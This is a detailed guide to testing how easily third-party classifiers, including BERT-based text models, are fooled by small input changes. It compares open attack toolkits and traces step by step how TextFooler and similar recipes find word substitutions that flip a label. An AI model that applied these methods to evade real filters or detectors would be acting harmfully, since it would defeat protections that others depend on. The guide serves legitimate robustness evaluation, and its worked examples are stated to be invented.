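# Measuring the adversarial robustness of a classifier you did not train, with open attack toolkits

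## What can a team measure about a classifier it did not train?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "pig" or "airliner" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers today are machine-learning models. Developers train a model on many labelled inputs, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions mostly match the labels. Then they deploy it on unlabelled inputs.

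Many organisations use a classifier that somebody else trained, either renting it from a vendor as a service or downloading a finished model. Their teams usually cannot inspect the training data or procedure, but they can send inputs and look at the answers. That is enough to measure how often the classifier is right on ordinary inputs, and how easily someone can deliberately cause a wrong answer by making small changes to an input. Researchers call resistance to such changes adversarial robustness.

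### Adversarial examples and their limits

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer while the correct answer stays the same. The best-known cases are images. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, an introduction by the developers of TextAttack, an open toolkit for attacking text classifiers, shows a photograph of a pig that a model labels correctly until someone adds a faint layer of calculated noise. The model then labels it an airliner with very high confidence, though a person sees no difference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the idea to work on linear spam filters in 2004 and earlier, before modern neural networks. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct such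 inputs with gradients.

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a vendor's service to label customer messages as "complaint" or "not complaint" and decide which ones its staff read first. The service labels "The replacement part arrived broken" as "complaint". When someone changes "part" to "component", the service labels the message "not complaint". The customer is still complaining about the same thing, so the altered message is an adversarial example. If the change had been from "broken" to "intact", "not complaint" would have been the correct label.

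The rule that says which alterations count is the perturbation limit. For images it is usually a bound on how far any pixel may move. If $x$ is the original image, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered one, a common limit reads

$$\max_i \, |x_{\text{adv},i} - x_i| \le \frac{8}{255},$$

which allows each colour value to shift by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

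Text has no such natural bound. As the TextAttack introduction points out, two texts are indistinguishable only if they are identical, so researchers settle for similarity. Some attacks change a few characters to keep the text looking almost the same, while others replace words and try to preserve the meaning. A tester can cap the share of words that an attack replaces, which is one in five in the message about the broken part. But a cap on word count would allow "intact" as readily as "component", so a usable limit for text also needs a condition on meaning or grammar. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues include this in their definition of a successful attack, which must fool the model and follow linguistic constraints. How well real attacks follow such constraints is a separate and serious problem.

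### Noise, poisoning and theft

Classifiers also fail on ordinary noise, such as typos and blurred photos, but an adversarial example is found by searching for a failure. Suppose a message has 20 words and each word has 10 acceptable substitutes, which gives 200 ways to change one word. If the classifier gets exactly one of these variants wrong, a random one-word change has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting it, while somebody who tries all 200 is certain to find it. Changing two words gives 19,000 more variants to try. A classifier can therefore do well on a noise test, which estimates how it copes with typical damage, and badly under an attack, which looks for the worst damage that the limit permits.

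Adversarial examples can be found without a sophisticated search. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing web page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used no optimisation, only simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. A measurement with a limit of 8/255 per pixel would generally exclude a cropped or masked image, so the choice of limit also determines which real attacks the score covers.

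Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker inserts or modifies training samples in a way that affects the finished model. In a backdoor attack, which is one kind of poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to cause an error. A team that tests small word changes would find this pattern only by luck, so a good robustness score is very little evidence that the vendor's training data were clean.

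In model theft, or model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to learn about the model's weights or design, rather than to cause a wrong answer. Theft can also help an attacker evade a model. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection system by training an imitation of it and using what they learned from the imitation against the real system. A local model used this way is called a surrogate model.

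Finally, plain inaccuracy involves no attacker. If the service mislabels a message exactly as the customer wrote it, that is an error but not an adversarial example. The distinction matters when a team decides whether to include such errors in the score.

### What the tester can see

How well a team can search for adversarial inputs depends on what the classifier returns. Each query sends one input and returns one answer. A query budget caps how many queries an attack may make on one test input. TextAttack's *Attacker API Reference* lists a setting for this, with no cap by default.

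A team that has downloaded a checkpoint, the file that holds a model's trained weights, has white-box access, which means it can use the weights to compute gradients. A gradient shows how fast, and in which direction, the model's error would change if each number in the input changed slightly. One computation therefore suggests how to alter all the pixels of an image at once. For text, the gradient is only a hint, because words are discrete and can't be changed slightly the way a shade of grey can.

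Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and call an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data "gray-box". This stricter usage rarely matters to a tester, because computing a gradient requires the model and an input but no training data.

With score access, the tester sees only the classifier's output scores or probabilities, such as a vendor's "complaint, 0.91". The tester has no gradients but can tell from the score whether an alteration helped. If replacing the word "part" lowers the score to 0.74, the tester keeps that change and looks for another. A standard TextAttack goal for attacks on classifiers works this way, lowering the score of the correct label until the model no longer predicts it. On images, an attack can also estimate the gradient from differences between scores, but this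 takes more queries.

A service that returns only the word "complaint" gives label-only access, which papers also call hard-label or decision-based access. The tester cannot see the drop from 0.91 to 0.74, because both answers read "complaint". The tester learns something only when the label flips, and so needs a different kind of search. *TextDecepter* (2020) and *LimeAttack* (2023) both present attacks that need only a text classifier's label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks, whether they use scores or labels, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

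A team with the weights can run every kind of attack, because it can compute scores from the weights and read the label from the scores. For example, sample code in the TextAttack reference loads a downloaded checkpoint for film reviews and runs TextFooler, an attack that needs only scores. Toolkit documentation lists what each attack requires. OpenAttack's *Attackers API*, the reference for another text toolkit, shows whether an attack needs the classifier's predicted label or its probabilities.

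A team that can choose its level of access has reasons to consider both black-box and white-box attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary customers use, and justify white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. Most of the people the complaint service faces can only send it messages, so a result from label-only access is informative about them. But nobody should compare that result with a white-box result for another model as though the two tests were equally hard.

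### The scores

The company has 500 messages that its staff have already labeled correctly. The team sends them to the service unaltered, and the service classifies 460 correctly. The team then attacks those 460 under a fixed perturbation limit and query budget. The attack makes the service misclassify 184 of them and finds no successful alteration for the other 276.

Write $N$ for the number of test inputs, $C$ for the number that the classifier gets right before the attack, and $S$ for the number of those that the attack turns into errors. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right:

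$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{C}{N} = \frac{460}{500} = 92\%.$$

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the attack finds no successful alteration. Image papers call it robust accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{C - S}{N} = \frac{276}{500} = 55.2\%.$$

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the attack turns into errors, and here the literature splits over what to divide by. TextAttack does not attack an input that the model already gets wrong, so it counts successes among the correctly classified inputs:

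$$\text{attack success rate (correct inputs only)} = \frac{S}{C} = \frac{184}{460} = 40\%.$$

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that compares attacks on image classifiers, divide by the whole test set. They record for each input the size of the alteration that misleads the model, and count every input for which that size is within the limit. An input that the model already gets wrong needs an alteration of size zero, so it counts as a success:

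$$\text{attack success rate (all inputs)} = \frac{(N - C) + S}{N} = \frac{40 + 184}{500} = \frac{224}{500} = 44.8\%.$$

With this convention, robust accuracy is exactly one minus the success rate, but an attack that does nothing already has a success rate of 8% against the complaint service. *LimeAttack* also calculates the success rate over the whole dataset, so the two conventions do not divide neatly between text and images.

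*TextDecepter* uses another definition, the difference between accuracy before and after the attack, which is 92% minus 55.2%, or 36.8 percentage points. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, from the documentation of a library for testing image models, makes the same distinction for accuracy. Its "robust" accuracy covers all samples, and its "adversarial" accuracy covers only those the model got right before the attack.

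| Name of the figure | Fraction | Result | Convention found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, correct inputs only | 184/460 | 40.0% | TextAttack |
| Attack success rate, all inputs | 224/500 | 44.8% | Cinà and colleagues; *LimeAttack* |
| Attack success rate, as a fall in accuracy | 184/500 | 36.8% | *TextDecepter* |
| Robust accuracy | 276/500 | 55.2% | Cinà and colleagues; HEART |
| Adversarial accuracy | 276/460 | 60.0% | HEART |

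All five rows describe one run of one attack. The figures differ more when the classifier is less accurate to begin with. The TextAttack introduction gives a real example, in which DeepWordBug, an attack that makes typo-like changes, targeted a small neural network that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. The model got 157 of 200 reviews right (78.5%), and the attack turned 128 of those into errors. TextAttack reports a success rate of 81.5% (128/157) and an accuracy under attack of 14.5% (29/200). Counting the 43 original errors as successes raises the success rate to 85.5%, while the fall in accuracy is 64 percentage points.

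The label in a toolkit's output also does not show which messages a success rate covers. OpenAttack computes its "Attack Success Rate" by dividing successes by all the instances it received. The denominator is 500 if the team passes in all 500 messages, but 460 if it first removes the 40 that the service gets wrong. OpenAttack prints the same label in both cases.

Anyone who knows the clean accuracy can convert between the two main conventions. The success rate over all inputs is one minus accuracy under attack. The success rate over correct inputs is

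$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}} = 1 - \frac{0.552}{0.92} = 0.40.$$

The 40% attack success rate can mislead without the clean accuracy. A rival service might classify only 400 of the 500 messages correctly and then misclassify 160 of those under attack. The attack's success rate over correctly classified messages would also be 40%, but the service's accuracy under attack would be 48%, seven points below the first vendor's. Accuracy under attack is the better figure to lead with, and clean accuracy should appear next to it.

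A report of an attack's success rate should also state the perturbation limit. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that success rate is highly sensitive to this limit, so an attack can look strong at one value and weak at another. One remedy is to plot robust accuracy against the limit. For an image classifier, the curve starts at clean accuracy, where the limit is zero, and falls as the limit increases. For a text classifier, a tester can draw a rougher curve by allowing one changed word, then two, and so on.

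A single total also doesn't show which kinds of errors the attack caused. With two labels, an attack can make the service miss a real complaint or flag a false one, and the company may care much more about the missed complaints. The team can count the 184 errors separately by correct label without making further queries.

An adversarial example proves that the classifier has a weakness, but a failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists. A better search could succeed on some of the 276 messages where this one failed, which would lower the 55.2% figure. That figure is therefore an upper bound for these 500 messages under this limit, provided that the 184 altered messages keep their correct labels.

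## Which open attack toolkits exist, and what does each one test?

When an attack finds no successful alteration for 276 of the complaint service's messages, the service may be robust on them, or the attack may be badly programmed. Researchers met this problem early because each group wrote its own code for the published attacks. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, warned that results from separate implementations could not be compared, since a high accuracy might only reflect a weak implementation of the attack. They offered CleverHans, a library of attacks, so that everyone could run the same code.

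Several groups have since published toolkits of their own, so a team can now measure a classifier's robustness without programming an attack, but it still has to connect the toolkit to the classifier. For a downloaded model, the team loads the weights in a framework for building and running neural networks, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. For a vendor's service, it writes a short function that sends the toolkit's inputs to the service and returns the answers.

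### CleverHans

CleverHans dates from September 2016. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot used to maintain it, and the CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto now does. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. Similarly, a model can score well on familiar test data without having learned the task.

The library tests image classifiers, mostly with attacks that need the model's weights. Version 2.1.0 contained eleven attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, which alters an image in a single step; projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps; and the slower Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

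According to its release note, CleverHans 4.0.0, the current version, supports JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 but no longer supports TensorFlow 1, for which the developers originally wrote the library. Each framework has its own folder of attacks. All three folders include the fast gradient sign method and PGD, which the tutorials cover. The PyTorch folder also has Carlini-Wagner; SPSA, which estimates gradients from scores; and HopSkipJump, which needs only labels.

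Anyone using older material may look for attacks that CleverHans no longer includes. *CleverHans*, a catalogue entry written five days after the release, notes that not everything from version 3.1.0 seemed to have been carried over. On the project's own documentation site, CleverHans' *attacks module* still describes classes that need a TensorFlow "session", a feature of the old interface.

Snyk's *cleverhans* page, on a site that rates software packages, dates version 4.0.0 to 24 July 2021, and DepScope's *cleverhans* page, on a similar site, still listed it as the latest version in May 2026. The project's public code repository last changed in April 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans*, a record from a service that monitors open-source projects, shows no code changes in the year before its 2025 survey. A newcomer could easily take the project for an active one, because the repository's introduction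 describes the library as "under continual development" and more than 6,000 GitHub users have starred it.

It is uncertain whether CleverHans 4.0.0 works on a current Python. The developers tested it with Python 3.6, PyTorch 1.7 and TensorFlow 2.4, and Python 3.6 has had no security updates since December 2021. The file on PyPI, the Python Package Index, is tagged for any Python 3, so the tag should not make the installer reject it. But CleverHans also requires nose, an old program for running software tests. Weinelt's *python3{11,12}Packages.nose* removed nose from a Linux software collection because it was unmaintained and did not work on Python 3.12. The attacks might still run, since they have no obvious need for a test program. DepScope rates the package "safe to use" and lists no known vulnerabilities, but this doesn't show that the attacks run.

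CleverHans is a poor choice for a team starting now. It is now best used to repeat an older published measurement, with the version the original study used installed in a separate environment with an old version of Python.

The project's advice on reporting is less dated than its code. The developers ask users to state the version, the attack and every setting. Their sample report lists version 4.0.0, the fast gradient method, a maximum pixel change of 0.3 and an accuracy of 71.3%. That limit is more than nine times the 8/255 that many image papers use, so a reader who saw only the accuracy could not tell how hard the test was.

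### Foolbox, Torchattacks and AutoAttack

Foolbox, from the Bethge Lab at the University of Tübingen, is a better choice for the same kind of work. Its developers rewrote it for version 3 so that one set of attacks runs directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX and handles many images at once. Most attacks in Foolbox's reference list come in several versions, each with a prefix for its perturbation limit. "Linf" limits the largest change to any one pixel value, as in the 8/255 rule, while "L2" limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 attack can therefore alter a few pixels heavily if it leaves the rest unchanged.

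Most of Foolbox's attacks need the model's weights, but the Boundary Attack, introduced by members of the same lab, needs only the predicted labels. Foolbox also includes attacks that only add random noise. A team can run these and PGD under the same perturbation limit to see how much of the drop in accuracy comes from PGD's search.

Foolbox was tested with PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3, which date from the winter of 2021–22, according to *Foolbox Native*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's introduction. Newer versions may well work, but a team should try Foolbox on a small model before building a measurement around it. Cinà and colleagues found that the strongest attack implementations often came from Foolbox, AdvLib (a smaller research library) or the code of an attack's inventors, and less consistently from ART or CleverHans.

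Hoki Kim's *Torchattacks* (2020) works only with PyTorch and takes very little code to use. The tester names an attack, the model and the limit, passes in labelled images and gets altered images back. In one example, the attack has a limit of 8/255 and takes two steps of 4/255 each. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, which often causes trouble because many downloaded models expect images that the user has already shifted and rescaled. The usual solution is to build the rescaling into the model, so that the attack works on ordinary pixel values.

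Torchattacks also includes VANILA, an attack that returns every image unchanged. Running it first should give exactly the clean accuracy. If it doesn't, the images, labels or scaling are wrong, and a real attack isn't worth running yet.

With either library, the tester must choose an attack and its settings, and may choose badly. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Three use gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores, so it can still succeed when the gradients are misleading. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attack implementations on image classifiers and found that none always produced the smallest successful change, which supports combining attacks.

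AutoAttack suits a downloaded image classifier whose weights the team can load. It is much less suitable for a vendor's image service, because three of its four attacks need gradients that the service would not provide.

RobustBench provides a public ranking of image classifiers, based mainly on AutoAttack, and a collection of downloadable models. Before testing anything, a team can check whether its model is on the list. If it is, somebody has already done the standard measurement. If not, the team can download a listed model, run AutoAttack on it and compare the result with the published figure. A large difference means something is wrong with the team's setup. But RobustBench covers only a few standard image datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with fixed limits on how much an attack can change an image, so a good ranking is weak evidence of robustness on photographs from a factory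 or a hospital.

### ART and HEART

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers more kinds of models than any of these toolkits. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an account of the project's early history, explains that version 1.0 extended the library from neural networks to conventional machine-learning models, and from images to other data, including tables. IBM particularly wanted to help businesses, whose data are often in tables. LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts the project.

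PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists support for TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, and for XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn, which many companies use for tabular data. ART can also attack a classifier using only a prediction function, so it works with a vendor's service. One such attack, HopSkipJump, needs only the predicted labels.

The page groups ART's tools under four threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. Evasion attacks use adversarial examples. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data and extraction attacks steal the model, as described in the previous section. Inference attacks try to recover information about the training data. A report that a team "tested the model with ART" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the attack.

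Some evasion attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are not bound by a small pixel limit. One is the adversarial patch, which covers part of an image with a calculated pattern. By default, the attack rotates the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and varies its size while optimising the pattern. Someone could print such a patch and hold it in front of a camera, which is hardly possible with faint noise of 8/255. Patch attacks and small-noise attacks therefore represent different attackers, and robustness to one is little evidence of robustness to the other.

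Tables need more care than images because ART has no information about what the columns mean. If a bank tests a loan-approval model with an attack that can change every column slightly, the attack could produce an applicant with 2.3 children or an age that doesn't match the date of birth. The bank has to specify which columns an applicant could really change, and by how much, or the score will include attacks that nobody could carry out.

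ART is reasonably well maintained, though not updated often. The download-counting site pepy.tech, on its page *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, dates version 1.20.1 to 7 July 2025, and that was still the latest version in June 2026. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists the main changes in the previous release, which added support for recent YOLO models, which locate objects in images, and removed support for TensorFlow 1 and the MXNet framework. A team with an old TensorFlow 1 model would therefore need an earlier version.

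HEART is IBM's "hardened extension" of ART for formal testing of image classifiers and object detectors. It supports a common interface from a US Department of Defense testing programme, which lets models, datasets and attacks from different suppliers work together. HEART suits organisations that already use that interface. For a team with one downloaded classifier, plain ART requires less setup.

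### TextAttack and OpenAttack

TextAttack can test the complaint service because its attacks replace words or characters. Image toolkits change pixel values, so they don't work on text. QData, a research group at the University of Virginia, maintains TextAttack.

The main feature of TextAttack is its collection of attack recipes, ready-made attacks that its developers assembled from published papers. PyPI's *TextAttack* page lists 18 recipes for classification, two for systems that generate text, such as translators, and a general one. They suit different worries about the complaint service:

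- TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, as in the change from "part" to "component".
- BAE and BERT-Attack ask a language model which words would fit in the gap.
- DeepWordBug and Pruthi make typo-like changes, which a customer might also make by accident.
- Bad Characters uses invisible characters and letters that look alike, so that the message can look the same on screen while the classifier receives different text.

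The "input-reduction" recipe is an exception. It deletes words as long as the prediction stays the same, which helps researchers see what a model relies on. A "success" with this recipe is not an adversarial example, so a team should not count it in an attack success rate.

Only two of the 18 classification recipes, HotFlip and A2T, use gradients. Most of the others work with score access, and TextAttack works with any framework as long as the classifier accepts a list of texts and returns an array of scores. If the complaint service returns "complaint, 0.91", the team's connecting function would return 0.09 for "not complaint" and 0.91 for "complaint". The order of the scores has to match the numbering of the labels in the test set. If the team swaps the two scores, most correct answers will look like errors, and TextAttack will skip those messages.

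QData's *Releases* shows that version 0.3.9 added hard-label classification, for models that return only a label. Many recipes still need scores, because they rank words by how much changing each one lowers the score. If the vendor can switch on scores, the team should ask for them before it starts.

TextAttack also includes common datasets and 82 models, by its developers' October 2020 count. A team can attack one of these models with a single command before writing any code for its own service. If TextFooler fails to run against a bundled model, the problem is in the installation, not the vendor's service. Other commands train models and generate altered copies of a dataset for training. TextAttack doesn't check whether these copies fool a classifier, so they are not adversarial examples.

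QData published TextAttack 0.3.11 on 14 August 2026, more than two years after 0.3.10, which was out by May 2024. The project is still active, but releases are infrequent. The developers still label it "alpha", meaning that its design may change. They set a minimum of Python 3.6 and added support for Python 3.11 in version 0.3.10. The package page doesn't list tested PyTorch or TensorFlow versions, and according to the 0.3.10 release notes, a developer disabled some tests because of problems with computing resources. A new team should install 0.3.11 in a separate environment, check it on a bundled model and record the exact package versions that worked.

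Bug fixes can make two versions of TextAttack give different scores for the same classifier, which is another reason to pin the version. According to the release notes, version 0.2.15 corrected one bug that made TextAttack report too few queries on average and another that made one component try the least likely replacement words first.

OpenAttack is the main alternative for text. The natural-language-processing group at Tsinghua University published it in 2021 with support for English and Chinese. TextAttack added Chinese later, in version 0.3.9. OpenAttack's attacks range from typo-like changes to rewriting whole sentences. Some need only the predicted label, so the toolkit is worth trying when a vendor returns no scores. It is also useful for checking TextAttack's results. If TextAttack finds many errors and OpenAttack finds almost none, at least one of the measurements depends heavily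 on the choice of attack.

### Counterfit and Dioptra

Microsoft's Counterfit and NIST's Dioptra help people to organise attacks, and get many of the attacks themselves from other projects.

Microsoft released Counterfit in 2021 for security staff who test many systems and may not be machine learning specialists. It provides a single command line for running attacks from ART, TextAttack and other libraries. The user describes the target once, including how to send it an input and read the answer, and can then try attacks on text, images or tables. The disadvantage is that Counterfit adds a layer of software, which needs compatible versions of ART and TextAttack that may be older than the current ones. For a single text classifier, using TextAttack directly is simpler.

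Dioptra, which NIST first released in 2022, is a platform for running and recording experiments. A user combines models, datasets, attacks and defences into an experiment, and Dioptra stores the settings and results so that others can inspect or repeat it. This is valuable for an organisation that tests many models every month, but excessive for one measurement of one service, because the team would have to install and run several connected programs and would still have to choose an attack.

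### Which one to start with

| Toolkit | Inputs | Access needed | Releases and upkeep | Good first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | Text | Scores for most recipes, weights for two | 0.3.11, August 2026 | A text service that returns scores |
| OpenAttack | Text | Varies by attack; some need only labels | First published in 2021 | Label-only text service; second opinion |
| CleverHans | Images | Mostly weights | 4.0.0, July 2021; inactive | Repeating an old published result |
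| Foolbox | Images | Weights; labels for some attacks | Tested with PyTorch 1.10.1 | Downloaded image model in any of three frameworks |
| Torchattacks | Images | Mostly weights | First published in 2020 | Quick trial on a PyTorch model |
| AutoAttack with RobustBench | Images | Weights | First published in 2020 | Standard test of a downloaded image model |
| ART | Images, tables and others | Weights, scores or labels | 1.20.1, July 2025 | Tabular model, or image service without weights |
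| HEART | Images | Depends on the attack | Extension of ART | Formal test programme |
| Counterfit | Text, images, tables | Depends on the attack | First released in 2021 | Security team with many targets |
| Dioptra | Depends on the experiment | Depends on the attack | First released in 2022 | Organisation that repeats many experiments |

If a toolkit's row gives only a launch year, a team should look up its latest release and run it on a small model before adopting it, because a launch year doesn't show that the project still works.

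The choice depends first on the type of input and then on access:

- **Text with scores:** start with TextAttack.
- **Text with labels only:** look for a label-only attack in OpenAttack, and check what it needs before spending queries.
- **Images with weights:** use AutoAttack if the model runs in PyTorch, and Foolbox if it runs in JAX or if the team wants to try particular attacks and limits.
- **Images without weights:** use the score or label attacks in ART or Foolbox.
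- **Tables:** use ART, after deciding which columns an attacker could change.

Scanners for generative chat models, such as Microsoft's PyRIT, instead test whether someone can get a model to produce harmful or forbidden output.

The complaint service takes text and returns scores, so its team should begin with TextAttack 0.3.11. TextFooler is a reasonable first recipe because it needs only scores and makes the kind of word substitution that turned "part" into "component".

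## How do the text attacks work?

TextFooler, the suggested first recipe for the complaint service, changes one word at a time and uses the service's scores to decide which changes to keep. Most of TextAttack's other recipes work similarly, differing mainly in where they get their changes and which ones they reject. These two choices often affect the success rate more than the search method does.

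### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack's documentation describes every attack as a combination of a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method.

The goal function decides whether an altered text has succeeded. For the complaint service, success means any label other than the correct one. The goal function also measures progress towards that. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the usual measure for classifiers:

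$$\text{score}(x') = 1 - F_y(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the altered text and $F_y(x')$ is the classifier's score for the correct label $y$. If a change lowers the "complaint" score from 0.91 to 0.74, this measure rises from 0.09 to 0.26.

The transformation generates candidate changes, such as replacing "part" with each of its synonyms in a dictionary. The constraints are yes-or-no checks on each candidate change. One might require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, and another might limit how many words can change. Together, the transformation and constraints define the perturbation limit, which is the set of altered texts the attack may use.

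The search method determines which of the permitted texts to send to the classifier and how to use the outputs. It can't send them all, because a message of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes for each word has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, that is about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$.

A team can also assemble its own attack. An example in the documentation combines synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, with a simple search and a rule that at most 75% of the words may change. That rule would allow three changes in the five-word sentence "The replacement part arrived broken", so even an attack with a limit can change most of a sentence.

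### TextFooler on one message

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which first ranks the words of the text by importance. For each word $w_i$, it removes the word and measures how far the score of the correct label drops:

$$I(w_i) = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus w_i}).$$

Suppose the complaint service gives "The replacement part arrived broken" a "complaint" score of 0.91. TextFooler then sends five shortened versions, with these invented results:

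| Word removed | "Complaint" score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| replacement | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| part | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| arrived | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| broken | 0.38 | 0.53 |

Removing "broken" also flips the label, so TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score, here from 0.09 to 0.62, which brings the importance of "broken" to 1.06. TextFooler uses the shortened message only to rank words. The message isn't an adversarial example, because without "broken" the customer is no longer complaining. TextFooler then discards stop words, common words such as "the", and works through the rest in order of importance: "broken", "part", "replacement", "arrived".

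For each word, TextFooler looks up near-synonyms in a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. These vectors have been adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and opposites lie apart. Jin and colleagues take up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Suppose "broken" has five neighbours: "damaged", "cracked", "busted", "breakage" and "interrupted".

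The part-of-speech check removes "breakage" because it is a noun. TextFooler then uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, to compare the sentence before and after each swap. "The replacement part arrived interrupted" is too different from the original by this measure, so TextFooler drops "interrupted". Both checks run on the tester's own computer without querying the classifier.

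TextFooler sends all three remaining candidates to the classifier. "Damaged" scores 0.89, "cracked" 0.87 and "busted" 0.80. None flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "busted", which lowered the score most, and moves on to "part".

The message is now "The replacement part arrived busted". Three substitutes for "part" pass the checks. "Component" lowers the score to 0.38, "element" to 0.45 and "piece" to 0.63. The first two flip the label. When several candidates succeed, TextFooler chooses the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, not the one with the lowest score. Here it chooses "component", and the attack stops with "The replacement component arrived busted".

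The attack used one query for the original message, five for the ranking, three for "broken" and three for "part", or 12 in total.

TextFooler also changed one word more than necessary. The service mislabels "The replacement component arrived broken", but TextFooler never tried that sentence because it had already replaced "broken" with "busted" and kept the change. If the team's limit were one word in five, TextFooler's result would exceed it, and the message would count as robust even though a permitted adversarial example exists. A search that tried every one-word change before keeping any would have found that example. If "replacement" and "arrived" had two candidates each, that search would have needed 11 queries.

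On longer texts, the ranking saves far more queries than it uses. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. One target was BERT, a Google language model that they had trained further on each task. On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, with an average of 166 queries per review and 16.7% of the words changed. On Yelp business reviews averaging 152 words, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6%, with an average of 827 queries. Attacks on news articles averaging 885 words took an average of 4,403 queries.

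If the complaint service's messages were about as long as the film reviews and needed as many queries each, attacking the 460 correctly classified messages would take about 76,000 queries. TextAttack avoids some repeated queries by storing the classifier's answer to each text it has tried. According to the 2020 paper that introduced TextAttack, this alone made one slow attack five times faster.

### What the other recipes change

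Five other recipes also rank words and then alter them in that order, but their changes and checks differ. The example changes here are invented.

| Recipe | Source of changes | Main checks | Possible change to the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbouring word vectors | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | "part" to "component" |
| DeepWordBug | Character edits | Total number of edits | "broken" to "brokn" |
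| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | No similarity check | "part" to "portion" |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for a gap | Sentence similarity | "broken" to "damaged" |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses, including word pieces | Sentence similarity, number of changed words | "arrived" to "came" |
| CheckList | Contractions, names, numbers, places | CheckList's own distance rule | None |

DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps characters. A person reads "brokn" as "broken", but the classifier may never have seen "brokn" in training. A spelling corrector in front of the service might stop this attack but would do nothing against TextFooler, so the two recipes test different weaknesses.

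PWWS ranks words by multiplying each word's importance by the best score change that any of its synonyms achieves. An important word with no useful synonym therefore ranks lower. The disadvantage is that PWWS has to test the synonyms of every word before it can finish the ranking.

BAE and BERT-Attack hide a word and use BERT to predict what could fill the gap. The predictions fit the sentence grammatically, but BERT doesn't favor synonyms. For "The replacement part arrived ___", it might propose "safely" as readily as "damaged". Only the sentence-similarity check can reject a replacement that changes the meaning, and it may not be strict enough. The BAE paper also describes versions that insert words, but TextAttack's BAE recipe only replaces them. To save time, TextAttack's BERT-Attack recipe tries 8 candidates per word by default, instead of the 48 in the original paper.

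The CheckList recipe makes changes that should never affect the label. It could turn "Maria hasn't received 3 parts" into "Anna has not received 5 parts". An error here is easy to explain to a vendor, because a customer's name shouldn't decide whether she is complaining. But the recipe can't change "The replacement part arrived broken", which has no name, number, place or contraction, so the attack fails and the message counts as robust. A team should report how many messages the recipe could alter, or a test set with few names and numbers will make the service look more robust than it is.

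### Why success rates don't rank the recipes

When several recipes are run against one classifier, the one with the highest success rate is not necessarily the strongest. TextAttack's 2020 paper includes results that could be misread this way. A small neural network that judged film reviews classified 77.3% of unaltered ones correctly. Its accuracy fell to 2.2% under TextFooler, 23.5% under DeepWordBug, 25.5% under BAE, 59.0% under the typo attack Pruthi and 64.6% under HotFlip.

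HotFlip did worst of the five attacks, although it was the only one that could use the model's gradients. It could change only a limited number of words, and TextAttack's version of Pruthi changes only one by default. TextFooler could keep swapping until it ran out of words, so its higher success rate partly reflects a looser limit.

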